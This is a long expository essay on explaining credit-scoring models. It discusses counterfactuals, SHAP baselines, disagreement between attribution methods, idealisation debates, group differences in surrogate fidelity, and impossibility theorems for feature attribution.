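
Wachter and colleagues think that giving people several counterfactuals will often help more than finding the single closest one. They would also consider whether a person can change the feature that each counterfactual alters.

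A counterfactual leaves out what counted in the applicant's favour, and it holds for only one changed case. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her she would have got it with $14,000 in the account. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed as well as her balance, and a complex model might refuse her again, perhaps even because she had saved more than $14,000.

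An "explanation card" gives counterfactual advice and states how far it holds. For one decision tree, trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark, the card advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. Any larger amount will also do, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of her dependents might alter the decision. The card is much more useful to her than the counterfactual alone, but the lender has to know where its model's decision boundaries lie before it can write one.

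### Baselines and correlated features

The SHAP calculation compared the refused applicant with the average applicant. Other baselines give different shares for the same score.

| Compared with | Baseline score | Share of income | Share of history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the average applicant | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| an applicant with neither feature | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| an approved applicant | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

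Each row adds up to 0.5. The comparison with an approved applicant probably comes closest to answering her question of why the lender refused her and approved someone else. American lenders already have to choose a comparison group, since the official interpretation of Regulation B allows more than one.

Some baselines look neutral only because of how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues explain a prediction for a man, using a model that includes gender and a baseline in which every feature is 0. If male is coded as 0, the explanation attributes 0 to his gender. If male is coded as 1, it attributes −10, even though the models with the two codings make identical predictions. An average baseline works better here, but it represents a person who is half male and half female, and no data set contains such a person.

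A harder problem is how to fill in correlated features that are not yet known. The lender that used postcodes refused 50% of applicants from postcode N and 10% of the rest, or 22.8% of all 1,000 applicants. For illustration, an applicant from group B who lives in N can be given that 50% as her score. The model never uses group membership, but the lender might have it on file and include it in the SHAP calculation.

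The marginal method fills in unknown features with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of what is already known about her. Learning her group then does not change the expected prediction, so the method attributes all 27.2 points by which she exceeds the average to her postcode.

The conditional method fills them in from applicants who match what is known. Learning that she belongs to group B now raises the expected refusal rate from 22.8% to 42%, since most of that group live in N. The shares are

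- group: ½ × (42 − 22.8) + ½ × (50 − 50) = 9.6 points
- postcode: ½ × (50 − 22.8) + ½ × (50 − 42) = 17.6 points

The marginal method attributes none of the excess in the score to her group, while the conditional method attributes about a third of it to her group. Both are correct, since the first describes which features the formula uses and the second describes what information the result depends on. Chen and colleagues recommend each for its own purpose, and say that spreading credit over correlated features, as the conditional method does, may help detect reliance on a protected trait. But it can mislead a developer looking for a fault in the formula. For example, the conditional method gave body mass index high importance in a mortality model that did not include it, because the index correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

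Marginal filling creates people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and relies on the model's output for them. Conditional filling needs enough real people who match, and with many features there may be none. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but suggested treating features as independent to make the calculation feasible. The widely used shap software package implements the marginal version, according to Günther and colleagues.

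Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a case in which correlated features could distort a refusal letter. They trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. In a simple linear model of the same data, the interest rate and any earlier default were among the strongest features. In the combined model, they ranked 12th and 16th out of 17 by SHAP value. The data also included the loan's grade, an internal rating that already reflected both. A letter based on the SHAP values would therefore leave out the earlier default, although it had influenced the result through the grade. Pratama and Tseng say such a letter may describe the model accurately and still be misleading about the decision.

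Smaller choices usually change explanations less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when developers sort numeric features into bins, such as age bands. With three bins, SHAP values typically shifted by about 5% of their total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top features stayed the same. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they do between two runs on the same case.

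### When methods disagree

For the refused applicant and the simplified model, the methods that give each feature a number produce these results:

| Method | Steady income | Long history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with the average | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Depending on the method, history gets a positive number because a long history would raise her score, zero because she does not have one, or a negative number because lacking one puts her below average. All three reasons are true, but someone who saw only the numbers might think the methods contradicted one another.

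Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. The data scientists instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

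Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. For example, suppose one explanation ranks income (+), history (−) and age (+) in that order, and another ranks income (−), age (+) and history (−).

| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | share of top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | those that also have the same position | 1/3 |
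| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on data that included COMPAS records with seven features, the records of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features, news articles, and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on at least some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loans and stronger still on the news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and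 Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Too few samples can't explain much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, and on the COMPAS data they computed the Shapley values exactly, from all 128 combinations of features. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may err in its own way. That may be part of the reason, but their results also fit the simpler explanation in the lender's table, that the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS and loan data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A linear model produces the same pattern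 without any approximation, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline.

In the same study, 25 people, some of them academics, chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%, often because of a method's reputation or because its answer matched their intuition. Fourteen of the 25 had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's figure that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all refers to 12 of these 14 people.

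More recently, Pratama and Tseng found the same problem in credit scoring when they compared average feature rankings from SHAP, for 100 applicants, and LIME, for 50. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Some of this gap may again come from differences in what each method measures, because a feature that few applicants have can carry a large weight in LIME's linear model and still move few scores away from the average. Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the two methods to get a more reliable ranking, but they concluded that the result was "not the consensus of anything".

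*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) offers a better approach for methods that work by removing features, as SHAP does. It traces disagreement between such methods to interactions and correlated features, and splits the cases into regions where both have little effect. In the original lender's table, the value of a long history depends on income, so the methods can disagree about its importance. Among applicants with a steady income, a long history always adds 30 points, so the methods agree. The drawback is that each region needs a separate explanation, and a model with many interactions may need many regions.

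Other researchers doubt that disagreement is always a fault to remove. *XALIGN* (2026) presents it as a source of insight into how the model behaves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes little sense, because every method depends on assumptions. They want anyone who publishes attributions to report those assumptions, including the baseline and the method of filling in missing features.

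This is reasonable advice for researchers, but a lender has to put some explanation in its letter. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) examined what European law requires of explanation methods and found no established way to resolve conflicts between them, so a lender can choose whichever method gives the most convenient answer. A counterfactual leaves less room for this. The lender still chooses which one to send, but anyone who can query the model can check whether a long history would have led to approval. "History: −0.25" can be checked only if the lender says what it compared the applicant with, as in "Your short history put you 0.25 below the average applicant."

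## Whether an explanation must simplify, and whether simplifying makes it false

"Your short history put you 0.25 below the average applicant" would be far shorter than the computation behind it if the lender used a large neural network. Some people suspect that any explanation of such a model must be false simply because it is short. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model's computation is too long for a person to follow.
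2. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow.
3. So an explanation leaves out most of the computation.
4. An account that leaves out most of a process misdescribes it.
5. So no explanation of such a model is true to it.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), an essay for general readers, presents a version of this argument as natural and then rejects it. If the argument is sound, the Court of Justice asked for something impossible in CK's case, a short explanation of the procedure the agency had actually applied.

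### How much an explanation has to leave out

A computation too long for anyone to follow can still have a simple result. Suppose the lender trained a network with a million weights on its two yes/no questions. A table with four rows would list the network's output for every possible pair of answers. The table would be a short and perfectly accurate account of what the network does, though not of how it does it.

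This resembles lossless compression, which shrinks a file by exploiting its repetitions and can later restore every detail. It works only when there are patterns to exploit. If a model uses 30 features and many interactions between them, probably no short description will reproduce all its outputs, so a short description has to be lossy, like a JPEG photograph. The doubt about whether a short explanation can be accurate therefore applies to models with complex outputs, a smaller class than models with many parameters. Even a huge model may take only a few steps to reach one decision, like the 14 questions in the tree with 10,000 branches.

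How short an explanation has to be depends on who wants it. An auditor can spend months on a model. An applicant won't, but she can ask follow-up questions, as physicians using MYCIN did when they typed WHY again. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, describes explanation as a kind of conversation and finds that people rarely expect a complete cause. More detail can make an explanation worse. Cardiff University gives the example of a rejected job applicant who is told that neuron 164 sent a signal to neuron 167.

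A person can take in more of an explanation through conversation, but there is still a limit. An explanation of a complex model to an ordinary applicant will therefore leave out most of the computation. The argument that simplifying makes the explanation false depends on whether leaving out parts of the computation amounts to misdescribing it.

### Omission and distortion

The explanation "You needed 60 points. With a long credit history you would have had 80" is true, even though it leaves out the formula, the training and every other kind of applicant. The refused applicant's friend drew a false conclusion from it only because he assumed it applied to him. So the fourth line of the argument is wrong as a general rule.

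Some explanations misrepresent details as well as omitting them. Philosophers sometimes call omission abstraction and misrepresentation idealisation, as Fleisher notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). The London Underground map is an everyday example of idealisation. Sullivan points out in *SIDEs* (2024) that the map omits detail and also draws tidy lines where the tunnels bend.

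LIME distorts too. For the applicant who scored 50, with a neighbourhood of width 1, it gave income a weight of 35.4 and history a weight of 24.6. These weights belong to a linear formula, which gives the four kinds of applicant these scores:

| Steady income | Long credit history | Model's score | LIME's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 20 | 16 |
| no | yes | 30 | 41 |
| yes | no | 50 | 51 |
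| yes | yes | 80 | 76 |

Whether LIME's distortion does harm depends on the question it is used to answer. All of its scores are wrong, but with a threshold of 60 the formula still gets all four decisions right. If the lender lowered its threshold to 35, the formula would approve the applicant who has only a long history, whom the model would still refuse.

### Why this rather than that

An explanation can leave out a great deal without distorting anything if it answers a narrower question. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to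 do either.

A contrastive explanation says why one outcome occurred rather than another, and it can answer that question completely by giving only the difference between the two cases. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it may be enough to say that the animal has six legs and not eight. A full account of the label would also need the number of wings and eyes. Similarly, if a loan applicant with 50 points asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the answer is her short credit history. If she asks why she scored 50 and her friend only 20, the answer is her income.

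*Explaining Explanations in AI* recommends contrastive explanations and observes that a program can compute the alternative case exactly by running the model on it, so the quality of an approximation is not a concern. The remaining concern is whether the alternative case is relevant.

That worry is serious because an accurate explanation can omit the main reason for a decision. Suppose a lender subtracts 30 points for living in postcode N and adds 10 for having a savings account. An applicant from N without a savings account scores 50 and needs 60. Telling her "With a savings account you would have been approved" is accurate and useful, but it leaves out that she would have scored 80 at another address, which she would need to know to suspect discrimination. Sullivan warns that such advice can hide the biggest reason for a decision whenever that reason is something the person cannot change.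 She would allow it if the lender presents it as advice and not as the reason for the refusal.

It can also be hard to find the right foil, the case used for comparison. A person who asks "Why was I refused?" has not said whom she is comparing herself with, and Miller concedes that this may be hard for a machine to work out. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports a criticism from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive. The reply to the sceptic does not require them all to be, because one short, true answer to a real question is enough to refute "no explanation".

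### Whether a perfect explanation would be the model itself

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known sceptical argument. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

Rudin's argument is a good one about surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate a black box, like Craven and Shavlik's tree. If the four-row table reproduces the million-weight network, the lender does not need the network. But the argument does not apply to a statement about one applicant. The letter about her credit history cannot replace the model, because it does not score anyone else, but that does not make the letter wrong. Rudin's phrase "completely faithful" combines being true with being complete, and an explanation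 can be true without being complete.

Rudin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produced them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate that used race could imitate this model fairly well, and would produce the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black," even though the model doesn't use race directly. Rudin would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

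A surrogate that substitutes race for criminal history is like a scanner whose lossy compression stores one image for all the characters that look alike, and so prints a sharp 8 where the page had a 6. A reader can see when a digit is blurred, but has no warning that the sharp 8 is wrong.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who contests a decision by challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. He adds that such explanations have no formal relationship to the model, which goes too far, since SHAP values are computed from the model's own outputs. Still, an applicant who refuted reasons drawn from a bad surrogate model would gain as little as the one who sent in her payslips.

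Asking what a particular reader will get wrong after reading a particular explanation is more useful than trying to settle the question by defining "explanation". Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that explanations in science have to be true, and concludes that what AI researchers call explanations are a different kind of thing. If an explanation must be a complete copy of the computation, the sceptics are right, but then nobody has ever explained why a car stalled. Defenders of simplified explanations could instead count anything that leaves a reader feeling she understands, but that definition would include a convincing lie.

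### The defence from idealised science

Fleisher accepts that explanation models work differently from the black box and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that this doesn't mean they provide little understanding, since some very good scientific models differ from what they explain in the same ways.

His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real molecules. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions, so comparing the two equations shows how much error they cause. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation does in a 25-litre container, and 25% higher in a half-litre container.

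Fleisher lists three benefits of idealisation and finds all of them in LIME. The first is simplicity, since people can work through a linear formula by hand. The second, "flagging", means setting a factor to an obviously false value, often zero, to signal that it makes no important difference. LIME does this when it greys out parts of a photograph. The third is focus, which can mean leaving out factors that do matter. For example, vampire bats feed hungry neighbours regurgitated blood, and biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually to explain how this habit could evolve. Those assumptions remove real influences so that the long-run benefit of sharing is easier to see.

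This defeats the claim that a false model can't teach anyone anything, but it is less clear that it applies to a refusal letter. Flagging works only if the reader recognises that the false value is deliberate. A physicist using the gas law knows that molecules attract one another, but an applicant who reads "history: 0" will probably take it literally. Sullivan similarly argues that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know where the idealisations lie. *Explaining Explanations in AI* also compares these methods to scientific models, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Fleisher because lay readers do not know where the approximation breaks down. The two sides agree about the science and disagree largely about how much the reader can be expected to know.

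Fleisher argues only that nothing in principle prevents explainable AI methods from succeeding. He admits that successful uses may be rare at present, since the methods disagree and people can manipulate them.

### What a good idealisation needs

One requirement for a simplified model is that its users know its limits. *Explaining Explanations in AI* says they should know where the model is reliable, where it fails, and where its reliability is unknown. It criticized the field for generally avoiding the work of finding this out. A lender has less excuse for avoiding it than a physicist, because it can run both its original model and the simplified one on as many invented applicants as it likes and count how often they disagree.

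The error also has to be small where it matters. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution built by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later removed the assumption because it put too much blame on farms. This cutoff might have done little harm in a map of pollution beside motorways, but the question was who was responsible. Cardiff University applies a related test, which is whether the omitted details would change the best point to intervene.

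Sullivan turns the requirement into testable rules. One is that the explanation model must give the same output as the black box for every input. Another is that changing the features the explanation model treats as irrelevant must not change the decision. The explanation "you were refused because of your short history" passes the second rule, because if the applicant lost her steady income, her score would drop to 20 and the lender would still refuse her. "You were approved because of your steady income" fails it, because without the long history that applicant would score 50 and be refused.

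She concluded that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. Her evidence was stronger for the first rule, for which she cited a study where the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. She knew of no direct experiment on the second rule, and relied on work in which researchers had tricked both methods into hiding the most important feature.

What matters also depends on whether the question is about the model or the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not establish how the world works. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its outputs the same way the world produces the outcomes.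 For example, an applicant can learn from a faithful letter that a long credit history is worth 30 points, but this is not evidence that a long history makes people repay.

### A surrogate that agrees nine times in ten

Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with a model on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust the explanations or the model. Whether this follows depends on which cases the surrogate and the model disagree on.

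Suppose the lender that used postcodes has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and its model refuses 18% of A and 42% of B. Two equally short surrogates each agree with the model on 900 of the 1,000 decisions. The first disagrees with the model on 10% of each group, which is 80 applicants in A and 20 in B. In each group, it wrongly approves as many applicants as it wrongly refuses. The second disagrees on 20 applicants in A, also split equally between approvals and refusals, and on 80 in B. Of those 80, it approves 65 whom the model refuses and refuses 15 whom the model approves.

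| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: refusals | 144 (18%) | 84 (42%) | 228 |
| First surrogate: agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| First surrogate: refusals | 144 (18%) | 84 (42%) | 228 |
| Second surrogate: agreement | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Second surrogate: refusals | 144 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 178 |

An auditor who studied the first surrogate would find the gap between the groups, while one who studied the second would conclude that the lender treats them almost exactly alike. Both surrogates are equally simple, so simplicity cannot explain why the second one misleads. But being simple, focused and right 90% of the time does not make the second surrogate a good idealisation.

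The lender could protect individual applicants by running both models and using the surrogate's reason only where the two agree. With the second surrogate, that would leave 10 of the 144 refused applicants in A and 65 of the 84 in B without an explanation. The others could still get a wrong reason, as Rudin's example of race shows.

The example's numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on two types of black box, using data on incomes, bar exams, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. Agreement with the black box was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than on average, and the mean gap between groups reached 7%. Retraining the explanation models to balance the groups reduced the gaps but did not remove them. The paper also proves that a surrogate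 misstates the gap between groups in a model's decisions by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, that difference is 25 percentage points, which turns a gap of 24 points into one of −1.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found a statistically significant difference in explanation quality between groups in 18.5% of 162 tests. Deleting the protected trait is not a safe remedy, because *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found that leaving it out could make LIME's explanations less accurate, especially for the disadvantaged group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, criticise the common assumption that an explanation method is equally informative for everyone.

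A lender that reports a single agreement figure therefore has not shown that its explanations are good enough. It would need a figure for each group and a separate one for refusals, since refused applicants are the ones who ask for reasons.

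## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

A lender can compute an explanation without any error and still leave the applicant unable to say how the model would treat her if her circumstances changed. Take the additive model from earlier, score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × history, and suppose a second lender uses a model that scores 1 if the two features are equal and 0 if they differ. A network with a single unit can do this:

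score = 1 − income − history + 2 × max(0, income + history − 1)

| Steady income | Long credit history | Additive model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

The four kinds of applicant are again equally common, so the average score is 0.5 in both models. An applicant with both features scores 1 in either model. In the second model, learning only that she has a steady income leaves her expected score at 0.5, and learning about her history as well raises it to 1. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two possible orders, so income gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and history gets the same. Both features also get 0.25 in the additive model.

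Both lenders would send her the same explanation. But if she lost her steady income, her score would drop to 0.5 with the first lender and to 0 with the second. If she lost her long history too, the first lender would score her 0 and the second would score her 1 again. She can't tell from the explanation which lender she is dealing with, though one extra run of the model, on an applicant with only a long history, would be enough to find out.

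### Shares that add up to the score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is not confined to small tables. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the applicant's score minus the average score in the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's share depends on its own contribution alone.

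SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often treat this as a reason to trust them.

If a model uses only income, the two properties imply that income's share is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose applicants' incomes range evenly from £0 to £100,000. One model's score is income divided by £100,000, and another model's score is 1 minus that. An applicant who earns £50,000 scores 0.5 in both models, which is also the average in both, so income's share is 0 in both. Yet a pay rise would raise her score in the first model and lower it in the second. A reader could also take the share of 0 to mean that income doesn't matter, although it is the only thing either model uses.

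The general proof extends this method. Changing the scores of people who earn far more or far less than £50,000 changes the average, and therefore the feature's share, without changing how the model behaves around £50,000. So for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, there is a model that behaves that way near her and for which the feature's share equals that number.

It follows that nobody can rely on the share to answer a yes/no question about the model's behaviour near the applicant, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. Let s be the chance of answering correctly in the worst case where the truth is yes, and t the same for no. Tossing a coin gives s + t = ½ + ½ = 1, and so does always answering yes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of using the shares can guarantee more:

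s + t ≤ 1

This is because two models can have opposite true answers even when the feature's share is the same in both. Someone who sees that share and answers yes with probability p is right with probability p about one model and 1 − p about the other.

The theorem's assumptions are mild. The feature must be able to vary continuously near the applicant, and the baseline must include something outside that neighbourhood (one training example is enough). The set of possible models must also include functions made of joined straight pieces. Neural networks with units of the form max(0, …) meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, a feature's share is its slope times the applicant's distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the slope, unless the distance is 0, as it was for the applicant on £50,000. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't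 cover the lender's yes/no features, because they can't vary continuously.

Because s and t are worst cases over all the models in the set, the theorem does not show that SHAP misleads people about half of the models that lenders actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves, score = ax<sup>n</sup> − x with a drawn at random, they prove that under a condition on the baseline the share has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, when n is 2, the feature averages 0 and its square averages 0.6, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the share is 0.4a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time if a follows a standard normal distribution.

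They also ran experiments on eight data sets, including one on credit approval and three of images. They trained ten networks on each and nudged features by up to 10% of their range to measure how the output responded. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets but no better on images. So the worst case seems to be a fair guide to practice, at least for these networks and these two questions.

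Similarly, *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that neither LIME nor the Shapley values underlying SHAP can reliably detect which features matter locally, even with exact computation and independent features. Better software would therefore not fix the problem.

SHAP values were only meant to divide up the gap between a score and the average, which they do correctly, but people use them for more. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. A trial that dropped a criterion for that reason would be relying on an inference that the theorem rules out in general.

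For very small changes, a plain gradient can measure sensitivity where SHAP can't, because the gradient depends only on the model's behaviour near the applicant. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose the score never changes by more than the feature does, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and an auditor wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can move the score by 0.01. If it can, the score must differ from its starting value over a stretch of feature values about 0.02 wide, which is 40% of the range being tested. Each query at a random point in that range then has a 40% chance of revealing a change, and five queries have a 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 92%, chance of revealing it at least once. If the score doesn't depend on the feature, no query will show a change.

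The number of queries needed grows quickly as features are added. For ten features that can all change at once, the chance per query falls to 0.4<sup>10</sup>, about one in 10,000, and the auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries for the same confidence. The method also requires a known limit on how fast the score can change. Such a limit would not help SHAP, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models that satisfy it.

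### How much an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther and colleagues ask a broader question about how much an explanation of one decision narrows down what the model could be.

A person who receives a decision may already know something about the model, perhaps that it is a decision tree. F is the set of models that fit this knowledge. Her score rules out every model in F that would have scored her differently. The explanation then rules out every remaining model for which it would be false. Günther and colleagues call an explanation trivial if it rules out none of them. "We refused you because your score was below 60" is perfectly faithful but trivial, since it is true of every model that would have given her that score. A plausible letter that the lender wrote without consulting the model is also trivial.

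Removing a few models isn't enough to make an explanation useful. The gradient of a decision tree is 0 everywhere except exactly at a split, so a gradient of 0 rules out only the trees that happen to split at precisely her income. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the set of remaining models becomes less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a set of models to fit random labels:

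R<sub>n</sub> = average of the largest possible (1/n) × Σ σ<sub>i</sub> f(x<sub>i</sub>)

The x<sub>i</sub> are n random cases, each σ<sub>i</sub> is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and "largest possible" means the value for the best-fitting model f in the set.

We can work this out for the lender's four kinds of applicant, using each kind once. Let a model output +1 to approve and −1 to refuse. If we know only that the model approves applicants with both features, the other three outputs are free and eight models remain. However the coins land, one of the eight matches all three free labels, while the fixed output matches its label half the time and contributes 0 on average. The complexity is therefore 3/4. Now suppose the lender adds the counterfactual that this applicant would not have got the loan without a steady income. That fixes a second output and leaves four models, so the complexity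 falls to 2/4, which means the explanation was informative.

With 30 yes/no features, the same kind of counterfactual would lower the complexity by about one part in a billion. With continuous features such as income, and no restriction on the model, it would not lower the complexity at all, because it fixes the output at a single point and a random case will practically never fall exactly there.

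Results for other methods follow the same pattern. One of these methods, the anchor, consists of a rule, such as "income below £30,000 and history under four years", and the rule's precision, which is the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | any function that has a slope everywhere | a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
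| SHAP, marginal version | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |

The failure of gradients is unsurprising because a curve that looks straight from a distance can have tiny, steep ripples, and its slope at one point then describes only a ripple. SHAP's failure is more interesting because SHAP uses the model's outputs for people throughout the data. But those outputs affect the applicant's SHAP values only through the overall average and through people who share at least one exact feature value with her. A sufficiently deep tree can give almost everyone else any output without changing her SHAP values.

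Limiting the depth changes this because a shallow tree has few end points. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight. The applicant's own result uses one, and a counterfactual with the opposite result must use another. That leaves at most six to fit everybody else, compared with seven if no counterfactual were required.

SHAP can fail in this sense even for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model of this general type. For these models, SHAP recovers exactly how much an applicant's income contributed compared with the average. But if the curve can be arbitrarily jagged, the contribution at £31,000 cannot be inferred from the contribution at £30,000. Amsterdam's developers could plot the curves, but an applicant with only her own SHAP values would have to guess their shape.

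A developer can make explanations informative again in two ways. One is to disclose that the model is simple, for instance that its trees have at most three levels. The other is to guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, which means that, for a given radius r and number δ, the explanations for any two cases within r of the applicant differ by at most δ times the distance between the cases.

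Suppose the slope of an applicant's score is 0.10 per £10,000 of income. She cannot work out from this alone what a £10,000 raise would do. If the lender also guarantees that, within £10,000 of her income, the slope changes by at most 0.04 for every £10,000, then the raise must add between 0.08 and 0.12 to her score. Gradients alone are not informative for the class of differentiable models with limited slopes, but Günther and colleagues prove that adding such a guarantee makes them informative for any model in that class.

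Counterfactuals and anchors have similar stronger versions. If the lender guarantees that a counterfactual is the closest one to the applicant, everyone closer to her than that counterfactual gets the same decision she did. An anchor with 100% precision likewise guarantees the same decision throughout a region. Both are informative even when almost nothing is assumed about the model. In practice, software finds counterfactuals with a quick search that guarantees nothing about the cases in between.

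Günther and colleagues conclude that people can deduce nothing tangible from current explanations unless the developer vouches for simplicity or stability, and they find it hard to imagine such explanations being appropriate under the AI Act. These conclusions go further than their theorems. The explanation "With a long credit history you would have had 80" is uninformative in their sense if the model could be anything, but it truthfully answers a question the applicant may well have, since she wants a loan and has no interest in reconstructing the lender's model.

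They anticipate this objection and reply that one cannot judge an explanation method by each explanation in isolation, and that the methods all examine the model's behaviour on other cases anyway. That is a good argument about how to judge methods, but it doesn't make a true statement about one alternative case worthless to the person who asked about it. The argument matters more for an auditor who hopes to learn from one applicant's explanation how the lender treats others.

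Günther and colleagues' measure also shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how much information it carries. A decision tree with 16 levels can have 65,536 end points, which is hardly simple, but because its depth is limited, SHAP counts as informative once the number of random cases is large enough. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure the amount of information. Until someone does, nobody can use the theorems to determine whether a particular bank's model is too complex to explain.

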